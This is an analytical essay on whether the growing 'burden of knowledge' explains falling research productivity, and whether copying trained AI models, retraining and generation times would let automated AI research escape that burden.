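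The main alternative explanation is competition for jobs. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1990, and they worked on the same topics as the people whose subfields had just changed. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) finds that Americans whose research overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive, more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write exceptionally successful papers. Mathematicians under such pressure might collaborate to spread their risks, even if they had no trouble learning the new results.

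Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at journals based in Japan, which had no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. Teams there grew about 7% more in the Soviet-heavy subfields, close to the main result. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), the later version of the study, also reports that the effect appears outside the United States and is unrelated to the number of Soviet scholars living nearby. These findings make local competition an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out wider competition, because mathematicians everywhere compete for space in many of the same journals.

 

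The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 8% estimate comes from comparing three subfields with three others, so something else that happened in one of them could have affected it. Agrawal and colleagues find extra growth of about 5% when they compare the top three subfields with all 30 others. When they use the whole ranking instead of groups, the relationship is still positive but no longer statistically significant, although it is in the Japanese journals.

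Agrawal and colleagues roughly estimate how much of the growth in team size the new knowledge explains. Teams in the Soviet-heavy subfields grew by 33% in total, and 8% is about 24% of that. With the 5% estimate, the share would be about 15%. Both shares could be too low, because the calculation assumes that none of the growth in the other subfields came from accumulating knowledge. They could also be too high for ordinary scientific progress, since researchers may find it easier to absorb new results gradually than to absorb decades of work at once. Knowledge probably explains a smaller share of team growth in a field like particle physics, which needs more equipment than mathematics.

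## How much of the fall in research productivity is due to the burden of knowledge?

AI systems that escaped the burden of knowledge would avoid only the part of the research slowdown that the burden causes, and nobody has measured that part. Economists have shown that it now takes far more researchers to keep technology improving at the same percentage rate. But the figures would look much the same if easy discoveries were running out, researchers were less able on average, or companies were worse at using new ideas. The burden probably explains some of the slowdown. A rough calculation from Jones's patent data suggests up to about a third, though the data are too weak to rule out more.

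### Measuring the fall

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known evidence that research productivity has fallen. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years for half a century. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by a factor of more than 18.

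For the whole economy, they estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and similar investments by the average earnings of highly educated workers. Their measure of progress is total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. These are the results in the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues:

| | Measure of progress | Average fall in research productivity | Time for it to halve |
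| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Transistor density | 6.8% a year | About 10 years |
| Crops | Yields | About 5% a year | About 14 years |
| Medicine | Deaths from cancer and heart disease | About 5% a year | About 14 years |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 5.1% a year | About 14 years |

US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity across the whole economy has fallen by a factor of 41. The fall is therefore not confined to research within each technology. If it were, research productivity could stay stable overall as people invented new technologies, as when electricity followed steam power. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the individual firms studied, although the data on firms are worse.

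The fall in research productivity per doubling differs between fields much more than the annual rates do. Chip density doubles every two years, so each doubling lowers research productivity by only about 13%. Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year. At that rate they take about 46 years to double, and research productivity falls by about 90% in that time. In the idea production function, with λ at 1, β is about 0.2 for chips and 3.3 for crops. Even a reliable estimate of the burden's share for the whole economy might therefore be a poor guide to any particular field.

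### Why the method can't separate the burden from fishing out

Some of the fall comes from measuring progress in percentages. If a fixed team of plant breeders raises yields by one bushel per acre every year, each bushel is a smaller percentage of the total than the last, so the team's research productivity falls. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" According to the OECD, the dispute over the paper is largely about whether research productivity should be measured using percentage growth.

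Benjamin Jones's model shows how the other causes get mixed together, since β combines them:

β = 1 − a + m(d − 1/c)

The 1 comes from measuring progress in percentages, a is negative if fishing out dominates, and m(d − 1/c) is the burden of knowledge. We can at best learn the total from data on growth and the number of researchers.

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that β is 1.8 for the US economy between 1960 and 2017 if researchers' average ability stayed the same. A β of 1.8 could mean that a is −0.8 and there is no burden, or that a is 0.2 and the burden adds 1. The economy would have grown the same way in both cases, but removing the burden would leave β at 1.8 in the first case and reduce it to 0.8 in the second.

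More data of the same kind wouldn't do much to separate the burden of knowledge from fishing out, because a field that advances quickly both uses up its easy discoveries and gives newcomers more to learn. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because research effort there rose so fast, which fits either explanation. They describe Benjamin Jones's evidence on inventors' ages and teams as complementary to their own, but their calculations do not divide the decline between the two explanations.

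The evidence for fishing out is therefore mostly indirect too. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* gives the intuitive argument that people can invent the wheel only once. But it notes that people may have become worse at finding ideas, even if as many good ones remain.

### Less able researchers

The number of researchers in the United States grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If many of the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, later recruits would tend to be less able. Output per researcher would then fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

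Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from earnings. Researchers' earnings have become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if a select group had grown to include people with a wider range of ability. Researchers who leave for other work also tend to have earned less than those who stay, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. They use these patterns to fit a model of who attends college and who becomes a researcher. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because many more people went to college.

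In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021, and at 37.6% in an analysis that starts in 1970 so it can account for immigration. They also compare scores on a US military aptitude test in two surveys of young Americans that began in 1979 and 1997. People who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

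I'd

 trust the direction of this result more than its size. The estimate depends heavily on the widening of earnings, which could have other causes, such as employers paying more for rare skills. If so, average ability fell by less.

Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for ability raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85. Since long-run growth in their model is proportional to 1/β, this is equivalent to lowering β from 1.8 to just under 1. Nearly half of the measured β would then be due to neither the burden of knowledge nor fishing out. A β of 1 means that a researcher of given ability adds as much to technology, in absolute terms, as one did in 1960. That could be because there is no burden, or because better tools have offset a large one.

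Unlike the burden of knowledge, this effect ends once researchers' share of the workforce stops growing. An AI company could also avoid it, because every new copy of a model is as able as the first. But this would be a separate advantage, so forecasters shouldn't count it as an escape from the burden.

Some of the evidence for falling ability could instead reflect the burden of knowledge. After adjusting for the year of each patent, Ekerdt and Wu find that inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They note that a growing burden could explain part of this gap if inventors now gain less from each year of experience.

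### Ideas that never get used

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity combines how well researchers produce ideas with how well the economy uses them. It gives the example of a better seed, which doesn't raise crop yields if farmers don't buy it.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They find that firms now produce more patents for a given amount of research, but grow more slowly for a given growth in their patents. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, although the data were too noisy to be sure that it had risen at all.

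The extra patents don't seem to be trivial. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar of research tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Yet the stock market value of the average patent fell. Asterisk attributes this to markets becoming worse at rewarding innovative firms, and cites evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

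If patents were a perfect measure of ideas, there would be little decline left for the burden of knowledge to explain. But firms may now patent inventions they would once have kept secret, or split one invention into several patents. The fall in patents' market value could also mean that the ideas are worth less. Weak markets are a poor explanation for the fall in research productivity in chips, because chip density is a property of products that firms actually make, but they could explain much more of the fall across the whole economy.

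### Do new theories and tools remove the burden?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that the burden of knowledge explains much of the slowdown. Tabarrok's post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputed the conclusion that Bloom and colleagues drew from their figures, but Tabarrok later conceded that the post had shown only that something was getting harder. Tabarrok then wrote a separate critique of the burden of knowledge.

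Tabarrok's main example is astronomy. By the 15th century, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe had built a system so complicated that improving it could take a lifetime of study. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre instead, and Tabarrok argues that later astronomers could then make progress without learning the old system.

Readers replied that this is an extreme case, because new theories rarely make old ones useless. Physics students still start with Newton's mechanics, more than a century after Einstein. Another reply was that whoever develops a new theory must understand the old one well enough to show why the new one is better, so only later generations can skip learning the old one. I think both replies are right. The astronomy example is also weaker than it looks, since Copernicus kept many of the old system's circles upon circles, and Kepler, who replaced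 them with ellipses, knew the older astronomy well.

Tabarrok's argument about tools is stronger. A programmer can build new software on a laptop without knowing how to make a processor, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. In Jones's terms, tools like these reduce how much each advance adds to what newcomers must learn. The replies about old theories don't address this. But tools can't have entirely removed the need to learn, or it would be hard to explain why mathematicians worked in larger teams and specialized more after Soviet results reached them.

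Tabarrok also suggests that decaying academic institutions explain why researchers are older, more specialized and more likely to work in teams. Cautious funders might favour established scientists, for example. This explanation, like the one about funding incentives that reward teamwork, fits universities better than companies.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning less likely to displace earlier work. Their index scores a paper highly if later authors cite it without citing the papers it drew on. Narrower expertise might cause such a decline by making researchers less able to see beyond their own specialty.

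Much of the decline in disruptiveness may come from errors in the data. A paper with no recorded references gets the top disruptiveness score of 1 if anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) finds that 97% of the papers with this score had no references in the database, although most of the original documents had some. Such entries became rarer over time, which made science look less disruptive. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with regressions that control for entries without references, and a smaller decline remains.

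Even if the decline is real, we can infer little from it about the burden of knowledge, because an ageing workforce could produce the same trend. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes evidence that younger scientists are more likely to replace established ideas.

### How large could the burden's share be?

To isolate the effect of the burden of knowledge, a study would have to measure how much a researcher's output falls when their expertise narrows but the supply of possible discoveries stays the same. No study discussed here does this. The opening of Soviet mathematics comes closest. It gave Western mathematicians more to learn, but it also brought competition for jobs and revealed that Soviet mathematicians had already solved some of the problems Western ones might have worked on. Any of these could have lowered American mathematicians'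 output.

Jones's patent data do allow a rough calculation. Research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, which is three halvings. Suppose that the trends Jones found between 1975 and 1999 held throughout those four decades:

- Specialization rose by 6% a decade, which would narrow expertise by about 21%. If output falls in proportion to breadth (m = 1), each researcher produces 21% less.
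- Teams grew by 12% a decade, which would make them 57% larger. If the extra members add nothing, output per person falls by another 36%.

Together, these would halve research productivity once, so other causes would have to explain the remaining two halvings. The fall in ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate would account for roughly one of those. If m is 0.5 and working in larger teams doesn't itself reduce output, as in Jones's model, the burden lowers output by only 11%.

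A third of the fall may be too high an estimate, because the extra team members surely contribute something and teams grew partly for other reasons. But the true share could also be higher, because the rate at which solo inventors change fields is a crude measure of breadth, and m could be greater than 1.

The calculation also leaves out longer training, because the count of researchers mostly excludes people still studying. Starting at 31 instead of 23, as Jones estimates for great innovators, shortens a research career that ends at 65 by 19%. A population can then supply fewer researchers, even if those working are as productive as before.

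## Does AI research itself show a rising burden of knowledge?

The burden of published knowledge in AI research seems fairly light, because newcomers still enter the field quickly and its main branches increasingly share the same methods. Teams have grown quickly, as they would if the burden were rising, but most of that growth probably has other causes. Knowledge that AI companies keep private could make the burden heavier. This matters because automation can only remove a burden that human AI researchers carry.

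### Larger teams

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of authors per computer science paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or without formal publication. The average rose from 2.64 in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025. In the categories closest to AI, it rose by 87%. Science and engineering teams took more than three times as long, from the 1950s to 2000, to grow by about the same proportion.

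Over the same thirteen years, teams grew by 55% in physics and only 25% in mathematics. Physicists and mathematicians had the same email and video calls as AI researchers, so easier communication doesn't explain the difference between the fields well.

The main AI conferences show the same trend toward larger teams. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 of them, reports that the average paper at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, had 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the average number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that single-author papers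 have almost disappeared from the top language processing conferences, where 99% of recent papers have at least two authors.

Highly cited papers have followed the trend too. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) lists the three most-cited NeurIPS papers from each year. Of these, 20 of the 30 from 2000 to 2009 had three authors or fewer, compared with 14 of the 36 from 2010 to 2021 and none of the nine from 2022 to 2024.

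Reports on new AI models can have much longer author lists. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, had three authors. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had eight. The 2024 report on Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 41, according to the reference list in *HexEval* (2026). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Qwen report describes a family of products and the other two papers each describe one research result.

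### Specialists, engineers or shared credit?

If two researchers who each write one paper a year start adding each other's names to their papers, team size doubles and so does the number of papers each person appears on, but the pair still produces two papers a year. If papers took more people's work, the total number of papers divided by the number of researchers would fall.

In the AI categories, team size rose by 87% and the number of papers each author appeared on rose by 70%, so the number of papers divided by the number of authors fell by only 9.5%. That ratio fell by 17% in mathematics and 24% in physics, even though teams in those fields grew less. The growth of AI teams therefore mostly reflects people putting their names on more papers.

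Some of this is surely credit-sharing. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) found that 1% of authors at CVPR, a computer vision conference, had their names on over half of its 2023 papers. One person published more than 80 papers at 11 AI conferences that year. Azad and Banu doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to 25 papers at a single conference.

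But specialization could produce the same pattern. An expert in testing language models might do two weeks of essential work on each of ten papers, and would look the same in these figures as a laboratory head who puts their name on every paper. The figures do suggest that larger teams haven't much reduced the number of AI papers per person, but they don't show whether the papers got better or worse.

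Many of the longest author lists are due to the scale of the engineering involved. One conference paper with 54 authors presents a 1.6-terabyte collection of multilingual text, and another with 77 authors presents a set of multilingual tests. Projects like these need some specialists, such as speakers of particular languages, but also a lot of ordinary labour. A third paper, with 100 authors, summarizes the results of research competitions and credits the participants.

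*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that papers written entirely within companies averaged 4.6 authors in 2021 and 7.7 in 2025, while the average for universities rose only from 3.8 to 4.8. A few huge author lists strongly affect the company average. In 2024 the standard deviation was about 34 authors for companies and 3 for universities.

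Both groups work from the same published literature, so any burden it creates should affect both. The faster growth in companies suggests bigger engineering projects, or knowledge that only the companies have.

### How quickly newcomers contribute

No study discussed here measures whether the people behind AI's major results are getting older, as Jones did for Nobel Prize winners. The nearest substitute is how long authors have been publishing. Mohammad (2019), in *The State of NLP Literature*, found that 45% of the people who published on language processing in 2018 were doing so for the first time. The median author was in their second year of publishing in the field, compared with their first for most of the period from 1965 to 1990 and their third for most of 2007 to 2015. A steadily rising burden would be more likely to raise the median, though an influx of students could hide the effect.

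More recently, Li and colleagues found that about two thirds of the people who published computer science papers on arXiv in 2025 had joined the field since 2021. This partly reflects the field's rapid growth. The number of authors nearly doubled in those four years, so about half would have been new even if nobody had left.

About three quarters of the new authors who joined between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Among the people Li and colleagues followed from their first computer science paper, about nine in ten wrote that paper with an established computer scientist. Of these, 71% published in the field again within three years, compared with 52% of those who started in teams of only newcomers. Established researchers may choose the most promising students, but they may also teach them things that are hard to learn from papers.

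Some newcomers come from distant fields. In 2024, about 26,000 people who had published only in other fields posted their first computer science paper on arXiv. About 40% came mainly from the life sciences and medicine, 35% from engineering, 8% from physics and astronomy, and 3% from mathematics. The annual number of these newcomers grew about 20-fold between 2010 and 2024, compared with 7-fold for people who had already published in computer science. These figures cover all of computer science, and a biologist who applies a neural network to proteins may not have reached the frontier of AI. Publication records also can't show how many software engineers have moved into AI, because many had never published anything.

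Researchers also move into AI from other parts of computer science. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tracked about 919,000 moves between AI, computer systems and theory. Of these, 54% ended in AI, so moves into AI outnumbered moves out.

Lu and colleagues describe the researchers most likely to enter AI as mid-career, with a peak at age 31.8. But their supplement defines age as years since a researcher's first publication, which would put the peak in people's fifties. If so, long experience in another field doesn't seem to stop people from entering AI, although they may keep working on problems from their old field.

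### Why narrowing attention is a different problem

Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They argue mainly that each breakthrough in AI attracts so many researchers that the field runs short of other ideas to combine into the next breakthrough.

To measure how concentrated attention was, they found the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, those common in that abstract but rare in others. They counted how many papers shared each word in a given year and calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often use for incomes. It is 0 if every word gets equal attention and close to 1 if a few words get almost all of it. The coefficient stayed roughly flat until 2017, with no similar rise after AlexNet. After the Transformer was introduced that year, it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025.

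They also used nouns to stand in for ideas. A noun counts as established if it appears in at least ten papers in a year and at least ten in the next, and as dead if it fails this test three years in a row. New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then less common. The total number of active nouns followed an S-shaped curve after each breakthrough and later fell below that curve, modestly after AlexNet and sharply after the Transformer.

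Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since researchers can develop new methods while using familiar words, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers*. It also notes that investment and computing power were growing at the same time, so the Transformer might not be what narrowed attention. The latest figures are especially uncertain, because a noun that first appears in 2025 can't count as established without data from 2026. Lu and colleagues themselves say it is too early for a firm conclusion about the period since large language models became popular.

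Even if they are right, narrowing attention is different from a rising burden of knowledge. Attention narrows when researchers choose similar topics, whereas the burden rises when they have to learn more before they can contribute. Narrower attention could even reduce the burden, because if everyone builds on the Transformer, a newcomer can learn one design instead of five. In the idea production function, crowding around one design would lower λ by causing duplication, and a shortage of other ideas would raise β, much as fishing out does. Researchers who knew the whole field might still choose similar topics.

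Peer reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. This might reflect the burden of knowledge, if each reviewer now knows a smaller share of the field. But Lu and colleagues suggest that inexperienced reviewers and poor matching of papers to experts could explain the drop. The mix of conferences also changed, as ICLR is the only one for which the supplement lists reviews from before 2021.

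### Is there less to learn, or more?

AI researchers have less history to master than physicists do. Deep learning has dominated the field only since about 2012, and its methods have often replaced older ones. Computer vision researchers used to spend years designing the visual features a program should look for, such as edges and corners. Neural networks now learn these features from data, so students can skip most of that work. In Jones's model, changes like this can make d negative for a while. They also help explain why machine learning researchers who kept to their old topics during the shift to deep learning lost influence.

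The field's branches have also moved closer together. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* maps papers by the similarity of their text. The branches formed separate clusters in 2000–2009, but by 2020–2024 their boundaries had blurred, and image research overlapped with language research. Someone who understands Transformers can now follow much of the work in both. Computer vision is a partial exception, because its papers increasingly cite other vision papers.

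On the other hand, researchers have more to read. The average NeurIPS paper cited about 11 sources in 1987 and 61 in 2022. The amount researchers need to learn has probably grown less than citations have, because search engines make it easier to find papers and cite them without reading them closely. New conferences have also created narrower communities. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) finds that most of the growth in computer science papers came from new conferences and workshops that deepened and diversified the field's research areas.

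Training a large model also requires many kinds of expertise. People have to clean the data, design the network, write efficient code for the chips, keep thousands of chips working together, and test the result. These jobs are hard to separate. If a model suddenly stops improving, the cause might be bad data, a rounding error in the chip code, or a poorly chosen training setting. Someone who knows only one of these areas may not know which colleague to ask.

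Much of this expertise never appears in papers. AI companies have large private codebases, records of failed experiments, and employees who remember why a particular setting is the way it is. A doctoral student can't learn any of this in advance, so new employees have to start after they are hired. (An AI system would need access to it too.)

Joint papers do little to spread this knowledge. Maganur and Kejriwal found that universities and companies published together only about 23% to 37% as often as they would if authors teamed up at random, or 33% to 47% after a correction for missing affiliations. People who change employers presumably spread more. No study discussed here measures how long new employees take to learn a company's private knowledge, or whether that time is increasing. The bibliometric evidence is therefore weakest for the companies most likely to automate AI research.

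### How much could automation remove?

The burden seems to be growing slowly in published AI research, though it could be growing faster inside companies. The 9.5% fall in papers per author since 2010–2012 is about 0.8% a year, and some of it is probably due to the arrival of newcomers, who publish less. Research productivity in the whole US economy has fallen by about 5% a year, though that is a different measure. Narrower expertise could also make papers less valuable without reducing their number, but nothing in the published record suggests that the burden is a major and growing drag on AI research.

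A slowly growing burden can still be large. Suppose a typical AI researcher has mastered a tenth of the field. In Jones's model, mastering all of it would multiply their output by about 3.2 if m is 0.5, but by only about 1.3 if m is 0.1. Automation could provide this one-time gain even if the burden had stopped growing and β stayed the same.

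## Does training one model and copying it remove the cost of education?

Copying a trained model removes nearly all the cost of educating each additional AI researcher. A developer pays for the training once, then runs as many copies as its computers allow, and every copy starts with everything the model learned. But the developer has to pay again for each new generation, and every copy still has to learn whatever its training left out. Models also seem to need far more material than people do to learn a new idea, which could be a problem once AI systems produce ideas that no human has written about.

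### Train once, deploy many

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the strongest case that automated researchers would escape the burden in a March 2025 article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies often train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, but one running copy needs only a few dozen. Because many copies can share the same training, a company can justify spending far more on educating one model than anyone could spend on educating one person.

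Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this leads to increasing returns, meaning that doubling the computing power more than doubles the output. Let T be training compute and I be inference compute, the computation used to run the copies. They make two assumptions:

- Doubling I doubles output, because it pays for twice as many copies of the same model.
- Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. If they multiply T by 10, they can divide I by 10^k and still get the same output.

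Together, these imply that output is proportional to

I · T^k

Developers make this trade in several ways. They can train a small model for longer than usual, so that each copy takes less compute to run than a larger model of the same ability. Or they can train less and have the model attempt each problem many times, keeping the best answer. Erdil and Besiroglu put k at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. (They call the exponent c, which already has a meaning in Jones's model.)

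Suppose k is 1 and a company uses 10^26 operations for training and the same number for running copies. Doubling the number of copies would double its output, and so would doubling the training, because each copy would get twice as much done. Doing both would use twice as much computing power and produce four times the output. An employer of human researchers can't do this, because it would have to pay separately to double each employee's education.

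Software that is twice as efficient has much the same effect as twice as many chips. The argument should therefore also apply to a software intelligence explosion, which adds no chips, if the efficiency gains apply to both training and running models.

The trade-off usually works only over a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu show that returns can still increase if developers expand training and inference together, without letting either get too far ahead. But the increasing returns must eventually end, because any task takes some minimum amount of computation. Erdil and Besiroglu don't estimate how many doublings could happen before then.

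The exponent k resembles m/c in Jones's model, where spending 1% more on education raises a researcher's output by m/c percent. If k corresponds to m/c, a value around 1 puts AI systems close to the case Jones set aside, where learning more is always worthwhile. The comparison is loose because training improves models' reasoning as well as their knowledge.

Someone can accept the argument without expecting an intelligence explosion soon. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040.

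### How many copies would justify learning everything?

Jones's innovators each pay the whole cost of their education. If N copies share one education, each copy's share of the cost is only 1/N of the total. The following version of Jones's model is an original illustration, not a result from the literature. A developer chooses the breadth b that maximizes the net value of each copy:

V · b^m − (bD)^c / N

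V is how much one copy's work would be worth if it had mastered the whole body of knowledge. D is the depth of knowledge, as before. When N is 1, the developer faces the same choice as someone educating a single person.

The developer should keep adding breadth until the next bit costs as much as it brings in. As long as c is larger than m, this gives

b = (m · V · N / (c · D^c))^(1/(c − m))

or full breadth, if the formula gives more than 1.

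Suppose c is 1, m is 0.5 and V/D is 0.1, so learning everything costs ten times what it would be worth to a single copy. The formula then simplifies to b = (N/20)².

| Copies sharing the education | Best breadth | Output of each copy, relative to full breadth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |

A lone researcher should learn 0.25% of the circle. If there are twenty copies, the developer should teach them the whole circle, and each copy then produces twenty times as much as the lone researcher.

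Deeper knowledge raises the number of copies needed. If knowledge gets ten times deeper and V stays the same, covering its full breadth takes 200 copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's computers could match millions of top researchers, so 200 copies is still tiny by comparison.

However, V falls as more copies work in a field, because they duplicate each other's work or take less promising projects. If V is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, as output per researcher is in Jones's model when s is 0.5, then full breadth takes 400 copies instead of 20, and 40,000 at ten times the depth.

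The number of copies needed could also keep rising as technology advances. Suppose d is 1.5, so that each doubling of technology makes knowledge 2.8 times as deep. If V doubles too, as incomes do in Jones's model, the number of copies needed rises by 41%. But software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so the supply of copies grows faster than the number needed.

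If V doesn't rise, the number of copies needed grows 2.8-fold with each doubling of software efficiency and eventually exceeds the supply. But a company that started with a million copies and needed only 20 wouldn't run short until after about 31 doublings, when its software was two billion times as efficient. Crowding would make the shortage come sooner. Even so, sharing the cost could postpone the burden for so long that some other limit would very likely come first.

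The illustration takes for granted that a copy with broad knowledge can put all of it to use, which is a separate question.

### Paying for each new generation

An engineer who learns a better way to train models can use it the next day. A model can't benefit as easily from a discovery about its own training, because the developer usually has to train a new model first, which can take months.

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published and describes as a rough research note, examines how much retraining would slow progress. Davidson starts with an estimate that, if retraining took no time, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, doubling the overall pace also requires halving the length of a training run.

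A developer can shorten training by giving up some capability. When training becomes twice as efficient, the developer normally uses the gain to produce a smarter model. It could instead train an equally smart model with half the computation, in half the time. This uses up one doubling of efficiency, so the pace of progress doubles after every six such doublings instead of every five, and acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

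This assumes that developers can keep splitting training across many chips. If they can't, the delay could be much larger. Retraining also matters more in extreme scenarios. If software would otherwise have to double once for the pace to double, it would have to double twice with retraining.

Davidson's simulations give much longer delays. They begin just after a 100-day training run has produced an AI system that can automate AI research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. In the version with retraining, half of the computing power used for that run goes to research and half goes to continually retraining the AI. In the other version, all of it goes to research and every improvement takes effect immediately.

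The table shows how long AI capabilities take to become infinite in the simulations. Davidson expects real capabilities to reach some other limit first, so the comparison between columns matters more than the times themselves.

| Software doublings needed for the pace to double | No retraining | First run lasts 100 days | First run lasts 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
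| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The explosion takes about three times as long if the initial run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days.

Davidson attributes the gap between the theory and the simulations to how suddenly automation arrives. In the simulations, AI takes over research while training runs still last 100 or 30 days. In the theory, developers have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. AI's share of research at Anthropic has grown over months, which fits the gradual scenario. But gradual automation helps only if developers choose shorter runs, and they may prefer to keep building the most capable model they can.

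Both analyses leave out improvements that don't require a new model, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running copies. Those could speed up progress considerably.

People seem to need longer training as technology advances. In Davidson's theory, even the larger delays for AI systems get shorter, because developers use some of their progress to speed up training.

### Can generation time fall to zero?

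Training is one part of generation time, the time one round of AI improving AI takes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that forecasters have neglected generation time. Economic models of AI progress often produce a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability passes every finite level. Ord calls this singular growth and shows that it requires generation time to approach zero.

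Each step of the loop adds a finite amount to capability, so a finite number of steps adds up to a finite total, however big the steps are. To get past every finite level by some date, AI systems would have to complete infinitely many steps before then.

That is mathematically possible if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, even though the rounds still shrink toward zero.

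If the rounds shorten quickly enough, growth can be singular even when the rounds add only a fixed amount each, or amounts that shrink slowly from one round to the next. Singular growth therefore depends much more on shortening the rounds than on making bigger improvements in each one.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can take just seconds to redesign the program that surrounds it, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the model itself never changed. Improvements to pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, take months to have an effect.

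In Davidson's theory, developers can halve the training time repeatedly, but a minimum generation time would prevent this. Suppose generations take 12 weeks, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and then one week each, which is the minimum. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability rises 16-fold in the first 22.5 weeks and then 16-fold every four weeks. This growth is extremely fast, but it is exponential and has no vertical asymptote.

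Ord expects growth to go through roughly three stages: it accelerates because generations are getting shorter, then becomes steadily exponential, then plateaus. Ord also warns that AI progress could be dangerous without accelerating. If automation made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would arrive every year. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, to show which path AI is on.

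### What each copy still has to learn

A model's training ends before its work begins, so an automated researcher still has to learn about papers published since then, recent changes to the company's code and last week's failed experiments. Companies can include private code and records in the next model's training data, but the current copies need this information sooner.

Copies of a model mostly have to learn by reading. The program running the model puts documents into its context, the text the model can see while it works. When the session ends, the copy loses what it learned unless it saved notes, and another copy that needs the same documents has to read them again.

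Training one model and copying it doesn't remove this part of education. Each copy has to do its own reading, as Jones's innovators do, although it reads far faster. For example, if a task requires 150,000 words of background, a person reading 250 words a minute needs ten hours, while a model might need minutes. But the person remembers some of it for the next task. A thousand copies without a shared memory would have to read 150 million words between them, then start again for their next tasks.

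Developers can reduce the compute used for reading by storing the processed form of a document, which several copies of the model can then reuse. They can also retrain more often. The compute needed for reading grows with the number of copies, but the compute needed for training doesn't, so a company with more copies has more reason to train a new model early.

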